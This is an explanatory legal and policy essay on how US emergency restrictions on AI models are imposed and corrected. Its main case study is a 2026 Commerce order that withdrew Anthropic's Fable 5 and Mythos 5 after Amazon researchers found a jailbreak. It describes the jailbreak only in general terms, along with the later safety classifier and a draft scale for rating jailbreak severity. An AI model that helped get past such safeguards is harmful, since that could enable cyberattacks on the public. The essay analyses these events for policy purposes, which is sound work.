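# Correcting mistakes in emergency AI restrictions issued without notice

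## How governments restrict AI without notice, and what counts as a mistake

An emergency AI restriction is a government measure that limits who may sell, export or use an AI model or chip, and that takes effect before the people it binds can object. Italy's data protection authority imposed one on ChatGPT in 2023. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent one to Anthropic, the developer of Claude, and within hours the company pulled two of its newest models for all users worldwide (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Officials who move this fast work from incomplete evidence, so some of their restrictions will be mistakes. Who can correct a mistake, and how quickly, depends largely on which legal instrument the government chose and what kind of mistake it made.

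### The ordinary route for a US regulation

Most binding federal regulations in the United States follow a procedure set by the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946. An agency publishes a proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, describing what it wants to do and which law allows it. Anyone may send written comments, which the agency must consider before it publishes a final rule with a short explanation. The rule normally takes effect at least 30 days later. Amending or repealing a rule takes the same steps.

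Notice and comment is partly meant to catch errors. The 2025 update of the Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (2016) quotes the Supreme Court's view that comment gives an agency "a chance to avoid errors and make a more informed decision". Comments also build the written record that a judge reads if somebody later sues. An agency that skips this stage therefore loses an early check on its facts and leaves the court with less information.

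### The faster instruments

The APA does not require a comment period for rules that involve a military or foreign affairs function. For other rules, agencies can use the good cause exception, which applies when notice and comment are "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest" (U.S. Code, 2014). The agency must include its finding and a brief statement of reasons in the rule itself. Courts read the exception narrowly, but agencies use it often. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that agencies published about 35% of major rules without a proposal between 2003 and 2010. Of those, about 77% relied on good cause. Major rules are, broadly, those with an economic effect of $100 million or more a year.

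An agency in a hurry often issues an interim final rule. The rule binds everyone it covers from the day it is published, and the agency takes comments afterwards, usually promising to answer them and publish a revised version. The Congressional Research Service cites a count by the American Action Forum, a think tank, which found that agencies issued no superseding rule, and so left the interim one in force, in 69% of cases under the Obama administration and 82% under the first Trump administration. *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* (Hart-Curran and Kranz, 2026) adds that a rule with immediate legal effect can change conditions before any court reviews it, so a later ruling against the agency may come too late to reverse the changes.

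An emergency order is a command to named parties. An old example from export law is the temporary denial order. Under a 1979 statute, according to the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a person's export privileges without a hearing to prevent an imminent violation. The order could last at most 180 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after giving notice and an opportunity for a hearing. Congress repealed most of that statute in 2018.

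The most important instrument for AI so far is the "is informed" letter. In it, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at the Commerce Department, tells one company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. One of the regulations behind these letters, BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, allows them where BIS sees an unacceptable risk that an item will serve the military intelligence services of countries such as China or Russia. The company may apply for the licence, but BIS starts from a presumption of refusal. The requirement takes effect immediately, and under a companion BIS regulation even a shipment already on its way has to stop.

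Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to exporters of semiconductors and chip-making equipment bound for China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The government does not publish the letters, and they often come before a broader public rule. Unlike an interim final rule, a letter involves no published finding of good cause and no comment period before or after it is issued. The military-intelligence regulation also sets no end date for the licence requirement.

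### Why a government might act without warning

Sometimes giving notice makes the hazard worse. During the oil crisis of the 1970s, the Federal Energy Administration imposed price controls without notice, and a court agreed that announcing a freeze beforehand could have set off a "massive rush to raise prices". A government that learns of a way around an AI model's safeguards faces a similar problem, because a proposal that described the flaw would reveal it to attackers during the comment period.

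This is a good argument for speed but a weaker one for continued secrecy, since the price freeze worked even though it became public the moment it took effect. The technique for defeating a safeguard may need to stay secret for some time, but the existence of the restriction and the general reason for it usually do not. Just Security argued in June 2026 that Commerce could publish guidance on the nature of the threat and the steps a developer would have to take to remove it. Without guidance like this, outsiders cannot tell whether the reason for a restriction still holds.

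### Four kinds of mistake, and the opposite error

A restriction can rest on wrong facts. Changji Esquel, a spinning company with a mill in China's Xinjiang region, says this happened to it. In July 2020 the US Commerce Department put the company on the Entity List, a list of foreign parties that generally may not receive US exports, after finding that it used forced labour. The company petitioned for removal but was still on the list two years later, when an appeals court ruled on its lawsuit without deciding whether the finding was correct. Facts about AI models may be even harder to settle. In June 2026 the government and Anthropic could not agree on whether the flaw at issue was grave or trivial.

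A restriction can also be too broad, covering more people, products or uses than the hazard justifies. The June 2026 letter, for instance, covered every foreign national anywhere, although it cited the regulation on the military intelligence services of listed countries. An order may also affect more people in practice than its text covers, because a company that cannot sort its users by nationality has to cut off its own country's citizens too.

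Another kind of mistake is a restriction that the agency had no legal authority to issue, however real the danger. For AI models, the main dispute is whether using a model over the internet counts as an "export". Under BIS advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, remote access to software is outside export control if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes these opinions as widely relied upon. It also cites a pending bill, the Remote Access Security Act, as a sign that Congress thinks Commerce lacks the power to control remote access. That argument is weaker than it looks, because the court in the Changji Esquel case gave no weight to the company's similar argument from an unenacted bill.

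Finally, an order may be right when it is issued but become wrong later. For example, the developer may fix the flaw, or models with the same ability may become freely available elsewhere, so that the restriction no longer prevents anything. A lawsuit against the original decision will tend not to fix this, because courts usually judge an agency on the record it had when it acted.

All four lead towards lifting or loosening the restriction. The opposite error, lifting a restriction while the hazard is real, is harder to see because a restricted company knows its losses and has lawyers, while most of the people whom a premature release would harm do not know they would be affected. Governments can also back down for reasons unrelated to the hazard. Rozenshtein noted that Washington wanted to end the June dispute quickly because a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry.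 An agency's withdrawal of an order is therefore poor evidence, by itself, that the order was a mistake. An order issued without legal authority can still be well founded, and a court that cancels such an order removes a protection that people needed.

### Who can correct a restriction

The agency that issued a restriction can correct it fastest. It can withdraw the restriction, grant licences under it, or narrow it, all without admitting an error. Commerce narrowed its restriction fourteen days after the Anthropic letter by exempting certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for one of the two models. But an agency that corrects its own restriction is checking its own work, perhaps alone. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, told a House committee in July 2026 that no other agency had reviewed the Anthropic letter and that the law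 did not require such a review.

Courts have three main tools. A stay temporarily suspends a government action while the court decides the case. A preliminary injunction is an order, made before final judgment, that forbids the government from enforcing the action. Vacatur cancels the rule or order. Someone who wants a preliminary injunction must show that they are likely to win, that they will probably suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, that the balance of hardship favours them, and that an injunction serves the public interest. A judge can weigh the danger of lifting a restriction too early when considering the last two requirements.

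Courts can vacate only part of a rule. In 2026 a federal district court in Washington vacated parts of an interim final rule on immigration appeals and left the rest in place, which had much the same effect on the people affected as narrowing the rule. The government has appealed. Courts can also send a defective rule back to the agency and leave it in force while the agency fixes it. This suits an unlawful rule that addresses a real hazard, but courts seldom do it when the agency took no comments before issuing the rule.

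If an agency withdraws or replaces a restriction while a company is challenging it in court, the court may find that nothing is left to decide and dismiss the case as moot. The company gets relief, but the court never rules on whether the agency had the power to impose the restriction, and the agency may use that power again.

A restriction can also expire on a date fixed in advance. The Regulatory Accountability Act, a bill in the 118th Congress, would have ended certain interim final rules after 180 days unless the agency had begun the ordinary procedure for replacing them. Expiry deals well with outdated orders because whoever wants to keep the restriction has to act. It can also cause the opposite error by ending a restriction while the hazard persists.

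Congress can change the underlying statute or veto a rule under the Congressional Review Act, but to do either it has to know what the agency has done. The export-control statute requires the President to tell two congressional committees in advance about proposed amendments to the export regulations. This duty does not appear to cover a letter to a single company, because such a letter does not amend the regulations. Commerce must also report to Congress at least every 180 days on its controls on emerging technology, but that may be too late to matter for a restriction that lasts a few weeks.

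### Why export controls are harder to challenge

Congress has largely taken export controls out of the system described above. Section 4821 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, exempts functions under the Act from sections 551, 553 to 559 and 701 to 706 of Title 5. Section 553 contains the comment requirement and the good cause exception. Sections 701 to 706 give people the right to challenge an agency in court and set the standards for reviewing its actions. The Commerce Department therefore has no duty under section 553 to give notice or seek comment on export controls, so it does not have to claim good cause when it issues them without notice.

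The statute makes two exceptions, one of them for civil penalties. The U.S. Code requires Commerce to give a company notice and an opportunity for a hearing on the record before fining it for an export violation, even if the fine is only a few thousand dollars. Commerce can send a letter that takes a product off the market without providing either. Unlike Section 4821, the 1979 law stated Congress's intent that the agency seek comment on controls with immediate effect after issuing them, and then reissue them in final form.

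The Act requires notice and comment at only one stage, when the government identifies "emerging and foundational technologies" under 50 U.S.C. § 4817. Commerce may then control the identified technologies, including through interim controls such as an "is informed" letter. On a plain reading, a letter about a technology that never went through the identification process skips the required comment stage. It is unclear whether a court would hear that complaint.

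Courts have been moving towards more review in other areas of national security. Donohue (2026) found that they have narrowed the foreign affairs exception and that a growing number of security instruments are subject to the APA. This does little for exporters, because Congress wrote the exemption they face into the statute.

A company claiming that Commerce broke the statute is left with only "ultra vires" review, in which a court decides whether an official acted wholly outside the powers that Congress gave. Judge Katsas (2022), writing for the federal appeals court in Washington in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo*, explained how narrow this review is. The challenger must show that the agency plainly exceeded its powers and violated a specific prohibition that is "clear and mandatory". A routine misreading of the statute or a dispute about the facts is not enough. The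 court also defers to the executive on foreign affairs and national security, and it doubted that an agency's breach of its own regulations could count at all. This review therefore offers very little to a company complaining that the facts were wrong or that a letter reached further than the regulation it cited.

An AI developer or its customers might use at least one specific prohibition. Federal sanctions law bars controls on "informational materials", and the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes Anthropic's model and its outputs as arguably such materials, but treats the bar as a limit that the export regulations lack. Section 4817, however, forbids Commerce to use its emerging-technology power on any technology described in the sanctions provision that contains the bar, so the limit seems to apply to a letter issued under that power.

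The exemption in section 4821 covers the APA but does not bar constitutional claims. Under the Fifth Amendment's Due Process Clause, a plaintiff can claim that the government took away a protected interest without notice or a fair chance to respond. Changji Esquel made a due process claim, but it sought its preliminary injunction on other grounds, so the appeals court did not rule on that claim. A plaintiff can also claim under the First Amendment that a restriction burdens speech. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) challenged export controls on encryption software in the 1990s and helped establish that code is speech. It now makes the same argument for AI models.

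Neither a due process claim nor a free-speech claim is well suited to correcting an ordinary mistake. A company that wins on due process will usually get the government's reasons and a hearing, which may not change the outcome. A free-speech claim can address a restriction that is too broad, but it does not depend on whether the restriction is out of date. Foreign companies often cannot bring constitutional claims, so their practical remedy for a factual error is to petition the department that made the finding.

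## The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic negotiated with the Commerce Department instead of suing over the letter it received on June 12, 2026. Commerce narrowed the restriction after 14 days and withdrew it after 18, whereas Changji Esquel was still on the Entity List after two years. The June order is a rare example of an agency quickly undoing its own emergency restriction, but it is hard to learn from because Commerce did not publish its evidence for the order or the standard Anthropic had to meet to end it.

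### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday, June 9. They share one underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5, the public version, had safeguards meant to block this. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that use the model to find and repair software flaws.

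*Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026) reported that the administration had already considered export controls some weeks earlier, after Anthropic gave a South Korean telecommunications company access to Mythos. The administration held off when Anthropic revoked the access.

Meanwhile, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, were testing Fable 5 and found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the cyber abilities of all frontier models, not only Anthropic's.

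The next day officials told Anthropic to fix the flaw or take the models off the market. The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic got. A source familiar with the company told Herrera and Nolan that it had 90 minutes, and that the government had never before suggested that exporting Fable was a national security threat. A senior White House official told Politico that the administration had spent hours "begging" Anthropic to cooperate and turned to export controls only when that failed, according to Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Both accounts could be true. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, spoke to senior officials several times that day and argued that the bypass was narrow, so the company had some chance to object. But the government had given it only verbal evidence, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the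 US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and 90 minutes is very little time to test a technical claim.

The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 pm. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes its main sentence, which required a licence "until further notice" before Anthropic could provide either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic disobeyed. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so by 10 pm it had switched off both models for everyone.

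Commerce may have intended the worldwide shutdown. A Wall Street Journal reporter wrote, in a post that Backlist carries, that Amodei told Lutnick on the Friday that the ban meant "we can't have the model out", and Lutnick answered, "That's the point." If this is accurate, better drafting would not have prevented the shutdown, because Lutnick was using an export power to take the model off the market.

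### The legal basis, and whether using a model is an export

For several days outsiders had to guess at the legal basis. Reuters saw a copy of the letter on June 15, and Bloomberg published it on June 16. Lutnick had relied on two provisions, the first of which was 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, the regulation on military intelligence. Freifeld and Shepardson's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reported that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. The second provision was 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), which allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used that power before.

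Lutnick did not mention cybersecurity or Amazon's finding, according to Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models*. He stated the legal conclusion that there was an unacceptable risk of diversion, but not the facts behind it. A foreign intelligence service could use a jailbreak, so the risk of diversion is compatible with the reported concern about the jailbreak, but the two require different evidence. Commerce would need to know who was likely to get hold of the models to show a risk of diversion, whereas showing that the jailbreak was dangerous would require knowing what Fable 5 would do for anyone who used it. Anthropic could not tell from the letter what it had to change, and had to find out in meetings.

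The main legal dispute is about the word "export". Under the export regulations, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States has made a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Rozenshtein separates three things that Commerce might be trying to control: the model's weights, its outputs, and access to the running model.

The weights are the numbers that make up a model, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy. They fit the regulations best because they are an actual piece of technology. But Anthropic's customers never receive them, so a control on the weights alone would mostly affect the company's foreign employees. Rozenshtein pointed out that these might include the researchers needed to fix the flaw.

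Outputs are a more plausible target for a rule about ordinary users. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and some answers about attacking computer systems might qualify. Commerce would then have to explain why it banned the whole model over certain answers. It could do so by showing that Anthropic's safeguards did not reliably block those answers, but the two sides disagreed about whether the safeguards were reliable. The Harvard Law Review adds that Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves and did not say which controlled items their answers would help anyone make.

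In practice, the order restricted access to the running model, and Commerce's legal case is weakest there. Besides the advisory opinions on remote software, there is a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that merely potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. A Fable 5 user sees the model's answers but never its weights, architecture or source code.

Commerce's best reply is that access to a model gives away some of its technology through distillation, in which someone asks the model a huge number of questions and trains a new model on the answers. Anthropic has itself complained that foreign laboratories do this. The Harvard Law Review compares distillation to working back from object code, the machine-readable form of a program, to its source code. An engineer can do this with much effort, yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports,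 and it is hard to see why distillation should be treated differently. The comparison is persuasive, but Congress has exempted export controls from most judicial review, so Commerce could be wrong about the regulations and still win in court.

Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser, went further, writing on X that the letter was "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all", according to Gizmodo. (An API lets other programs use a model.) On that reading, Anthropic could have left Fable 5 running, but it would have risked prosecution by relying on an interpretation that Lutnick had reportedly just rejected. A company facing criminal penalties will usually obey the widest plausible reading of an order, so ambiguity in an emergency order tends to make it broader in practice.

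A nationality rule also does little to stop a determined spy. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, noted that users can hide their location with commercial software and that nothing in the order stopped an American from passing a model's answers to a foreigner. This suggests the order protected people mainly by taking the models away from everyone.

### Two accounts of the danger

The fullest public statement of the government's view came from David Sacks, co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. According to Tom's Hardware, he wrote on June 13 that Amodei had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that the administration had issued the order "reluctantly". New Kerala (2026) quotes his argument that the bypass must be serious because it let people operate what Anthropic itself had promoted as a "cyberweapon". Sacks said the partner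 who found the flaw agreed with the government that it was serious.

Semafor also reported that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s Mythos model* (Nolan, 2026) notes that Semafor could not say how officials came to suspect this or what evidence they had. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos with the company. If the suspicion were well founded, it would be the strongest argument for acting within hours, but no public evidence supports it.

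Anthropic said on June 12 that the technique had found a small number of minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any bypass. In Anthropic's later, fuller tests, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, all less capable than Fable 5, found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how someone could exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic tried this task on eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them produced the same demonstration.

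Anthropic had an interest in these results, but some outsiders agreed with it. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports the views of two of them. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, said she had seen a copy of Amazon's findings and that the prompts were of a kind that supports defensive work. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, had spoken with technical staff involved and said the findings did not seem unique to Anthropic's models. Stamos organised an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. About 80 security executives and experts had signed it by June 14, and nearly 150 by June 16. The signers relied on their daily experience with comparable models, so the letter is better evidence about those models' general abilities than about Amazon's technique.

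Anthropic and the government were partly answering different questions. Anthropic compared the technique's results with what weaker models could produce. The government seems to have been more worried about what else Fable 5 might do once someone had bypassed its safeguards. According to Nolan, an administration official told Axios that other models did not pose the same risk because they had not reached Mythos's level of capability. A weaker model that matches the demonstration does not settle that worry, because bypassing its safeguards would not give access to stronger abilities.

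A better test would be whether Amazon's technique, or some variation on it, could unlock the abilities that only Mythos has. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of them and that nobody has found a universal jailbreak, one that would unblock a wide range of harmful behaviour. Commerce has published no result to the contrary. Anthropic therefore has the better evidence on what Amazon's researchers found, but there is no public answer yet on whether a variation could unlock those abilities.

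There was also disagreement about the standard the safeguards had to meet. According to press accounts summarised by Herrera and Nolan, officials insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many security experts say that every current model can be jailbroken in some way and that no complete fix exists. If Commerce had held to that standard, Anthropic could never have met it, and an order meant to last until the company fixed the flaw would have become permanent.

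### Questions from Congress and a customer's lawsuit

The talks had reached an impasse by June 16, according to Herrera and Nolan, but the two sides were working on a deal again by June 18. That day, two Democrats and two Republicans from the US House of Representatives (2026) sent Lutnick twelve questions. They asked for the factual basis of the military-intelligence finding and the technical evaluations behind it. They also asked whether other public models had the same ability, whether Commerce had tested those models against the same standard, what would persuade Commerce to rescind the order, and who would decide.

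A published statement of reasons would have answered most of these questions on the first day. The members asked for a reply by June 26 and offered to hold a classified discussion if necessary. But a letter from four members has no legal force, so Commerce could reply when it chose.

The only court challenge to the order came from an Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech. The San Jose company builds drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, and its platform depended on Anthropic's models. The company is American, but some of its software team are Canadians working from Canada. On June 23 it sued in federal court in Washington, D.C., asked the judge to vacate the order, and signalled that it would seek a preliminary injunction. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) quotes its claim that it could not later regain the competitive ground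 it lost during a suspension, which is an argument for irreparable harm.

Legion argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act, and it relied on a contractual right to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). It also argued that the model counts as protected "informational materials". Its complaint would have let a judge decide whether remote use of a model is an export.

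Commerce withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, before any judge had overturned it, and Legion dropped the case once access returned. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* reports that Legion's lawyer, Diana Shutzer, said afterwards that the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". There is no sign that the lawsuit hastened the withdrawal, since Anthropic and the government were already close to a deal when Legion filed.

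Anthropic stayed out of the case. When reporters asked about it, the company referred them to an earlier statement thanking the administration for its "ongoing partnership". It had good reason to be polite, since negotiation was likely to be faster than a lawsuit under a very narrow standard of review, and open hostility with the government could have endangered the stock market listing it had filed for. The party with the best information about an emergency order may therefore be the least willing to challenge it.

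### The narrowing of June 26

Two weeks after the order, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic again, saying he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide that model to organisations on an attached list, to their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. The list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The restrictions on Fable 5 did not change.

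Commerce released Mythos 5 first, although it had fewer safeguards than Fable 5. The protection for Mythos 5 had always come mainly from choosing who could use it, so a list of users could make it acceptably safe without any change to the model. Fable 5 was open to the public and depended on its safeguards.

Commerce could probably have attached such a list on June 12. Herrera and Nolan write that some weeks earlier the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos. Officials had since lost some trust in Anthropic because it added about 50 more organisations, including the South Korean company. That would justify leaving out the additions, but not obviously cutting off the organisations the administration had already approved, or Anthropic's own staff, during the two weeks when the company was trying to repair its safeguards.

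Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He cited "significant progress" and Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases, but did not say what the company had fixed. An organisation not on the list could not tell from this what it had to do to be added.

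### What had changed by June 30

On June 30 Lutnick announced that Commerce had withdrawn the June 12 controls on both models. He attributed the decision to BIS's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 went back online worldwide the next day.

The main technical change was a new classifier, a small AI system that monitors a conversation and blocks the main model from answering when a request or an answer looks dangerous. Anthropic sets its classifiers to also block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a user who gets slightly past them still reaches only low-risk material. It says Amazon's technique reached only this low-risk material. Anthropic trained the new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report, and says it blocks the technique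 in over 99% of cases.

The new classifier is an improvement, but it flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. When it blocks one, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to the less capable Opus 4.8. If Anthropic is right that the technique exposed only routine defensive work, the fix made Fable 5 less useful to ordinary users and did little to hinder attackers. Moussouris had predicted that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders.

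Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models, examined both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic reports that the researchers agree the safeguards are "extraordinarily strong". If that applies to the old safeguards too, it is awkward for Commerce, because the order rested on the fear that they were inadequate. But this is Anthropic's description of CAISI's opinion. Anthropic gives no figures and does not say whether CAISI tested the old safeguards against Amazon's technique.

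Anthropic also committed to giving designated government partners early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, so that they can test the models and the safeguards before a broad release. It promised to tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, to provide staff and a "significant" amount of computing power for joint research, and to work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

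As part of that work, Anthropic is drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a jailbreak on four things:

- how far it takes a user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how little skill and effort someone needs to turn it into an attack
- how easily other people can obtain the technique

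A scale like this would have given Anthropic and the government something specific to argue about in June. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would score low on the first measure, because weaker models could do the same work. The government could have answered with evidence about the other measures, or with a test in which the technique unlocked something weaker models could not do. The scale would not settle how high a score justifies a recall, and a government should not leave that decision to the companies that sell the models.

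### Kessler's testimony

In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, answered questions about the order at a hearing of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review applications for export licences. Kessler said that BIS does not "necessarily go through the same kind of interagency process" when it issues an "is informed" letter, according to S&P Global. This makes it easier to impose a restriction than to get permission under it. Commerce could on its own authority require Anthropic to obtain a licence, but the three other departments would ordinarily have reviewed the application. Commerce eventually relaxed the order by letter too.

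Officials outside Commerce took part informally. Bessent received the warning from Jassy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, joined a meeting with Anthropic on June 15. The Washington Post reported that the National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency controls even before Fable 5 came out. None of this was an independent check, because nobody outside Commerce had to examine the evidence and approve the restriction, and an official who has already called for a restriction is poorly placed to review it.

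Kessler also defended the basis for the order, telling Representative Pramila Jayapal that it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of disseminating the model. When she pressed him on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI and said that the government makes "its own independent assessments" of frontier models. He declined to confirm or deny that Jassy had raised concerns with the White House.

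Only about a day passed between Jassy's conversation with Bessent and the letter, which is enough time to try a technique but probably not to compare the results carefully across several models. CAISI may have relied partly on earlier work. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved its deployment. If so, Amazon's report would be the most obvious reason the government changed its position. Kessler did not say whether CAISI had reproduced the technique by June 12. We know from his testimony that Commerce says it made an assessment, but we learn very little about what the assessment found.

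### A mistake, a repaired hazard or a bargain?

The case that the order was a mistake rests on Anthropic's comparisons with weaker models, what Moussouris and Stamos said about Amazon's findings, and CAISI's reported opinion of the original safeguards. Commerce also did not impose similar controls on other models that could do the same work, which helps Anthropic's case, although officials had an explanation for that. On the other side, Commerce never admitted an error, and Lutnick's phrase about the risks "now presented" by the models implies that the risks had fallen since June 12. The phrase is weak evidence, because an agency that had discovered a mistake might well have used the same words.

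What the government said at the start fits the idea that Anthropic repaired a real hazard. The day after the order, Sacks wrote that the administration wanted to lift it once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak. Anthropic patched it, CAISI tested the result, and Commerce lifted the order. But the patch may not have made anyone much safer. A classifier that blocks one technique in over 99% of cases may do little against the next one, and according to Anthropic's figures, an attacker could get the same help elsewhere.

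There are also signs that the restrictions were lifted as part of a bargain. According to DW, Lutnick wrote that he had lifted them after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to proactively detect and address security risks. Anthropic's commitments to provide early government access to future models and computing power for government research do nothing to repair Fable 5. But Anthropic says that some of its commitments continue nearly two years of joint testing with the government, so they were not purely concessions to get the models back. A promise to find and report future bypasses is also a sensible part of any repair, since no safeguard is perfect.

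These explanations overlap. The available evidence shows that the restriction on Mythos 5 was broader than necessary, at least for the organisations the administration had already approved. Commerce corrected most of that on June 26. It is still uncertain whether restricting Fable 5 at all was a mistake. The way the restriction ended looks most like a negotiated repair in which the government also obtained promises about later models.

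CAISI's test results from before June 12, if there are any, would show whether the government had found anything in Fable 5 that weaker models lacked. The dates of its later tests would also help. If CAISI was satisfied with the new classifier well before June 30, and Commerce kept the order in force until Anthropic agreed to its other terms, the order had become a bargaining tool. If the order ended as soon as the classifier passed, Commerce probably cared mainly about the repair. It will also be useful to see how Commerce treats the next developer with an equally capable model and a similar flaw, because a rule about a hazard should apply to both companies.

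Although the order was withdrawn, BIS still has the power to restrict the spread of AI models, so the order may keep its value as leverage. Kessler told the committee that companies now know BIS can use that power if they bypass the voluntary process the President set up in June for sharing models before release.

On August 3 five members of the US Senate (2026) asked the administration for much of what the House members had wanted in June. They asked how a company can submit technical evidence and seek reconsideration or appeal, and how long a decision should take. They also wanted criteria for distinguishing an isolated jailbreak, a flaw that a developer can repair, and an ability too dangerous to release. They requested an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. Commerce could explain the June order the same way, giving its general reasons publicly and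 the details of the jailbreak in a classified annex.

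## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic and two conflicting court rulings

When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, the company was already suing the Pentagon in two courts over an earlier emergency measure. On March 3, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and excluded it from military procurement without first hearing its side. Congress has not shielded these exclusions from judicial review as it has export controls, so the courts could examine the government's evidence. A court in California struck down one version of the exclusion in August. In September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld another version that was based largely on the same memo.

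### Two uses that Anthropic would not allow

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic's terms let the Pentagon use Claude for work such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could pick a target and fire on it without a human decision.

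The Pentagon long accepted these limits. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked the company to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two, because it thought that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law did not yet account for what AI can do. Hegseth saw this as a supplier claiming a veto over military operations.

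On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 pm on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would either designate the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a law for compelling companies to supply the government, to obtain Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the designation implies that Claude is a danger to the military, while using the Act implies that it is essential. Dario Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

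The next afternoon President Trump posted on social media that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, though the Pentagon and similar agencies would have six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to designate the company. He also barred every contractor, supplier and partner of the US military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this meant an aircraft manufacturer that supplied the military could no longer use Claude even in its accounts department.

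The paperwork came afterwards, beginning on Monday, March 2, when Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, wrote a four-page risk memo. Hegseth signed the designation the next day. On March 4 Anthropic received two letters, each citing a different statute, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. That week the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

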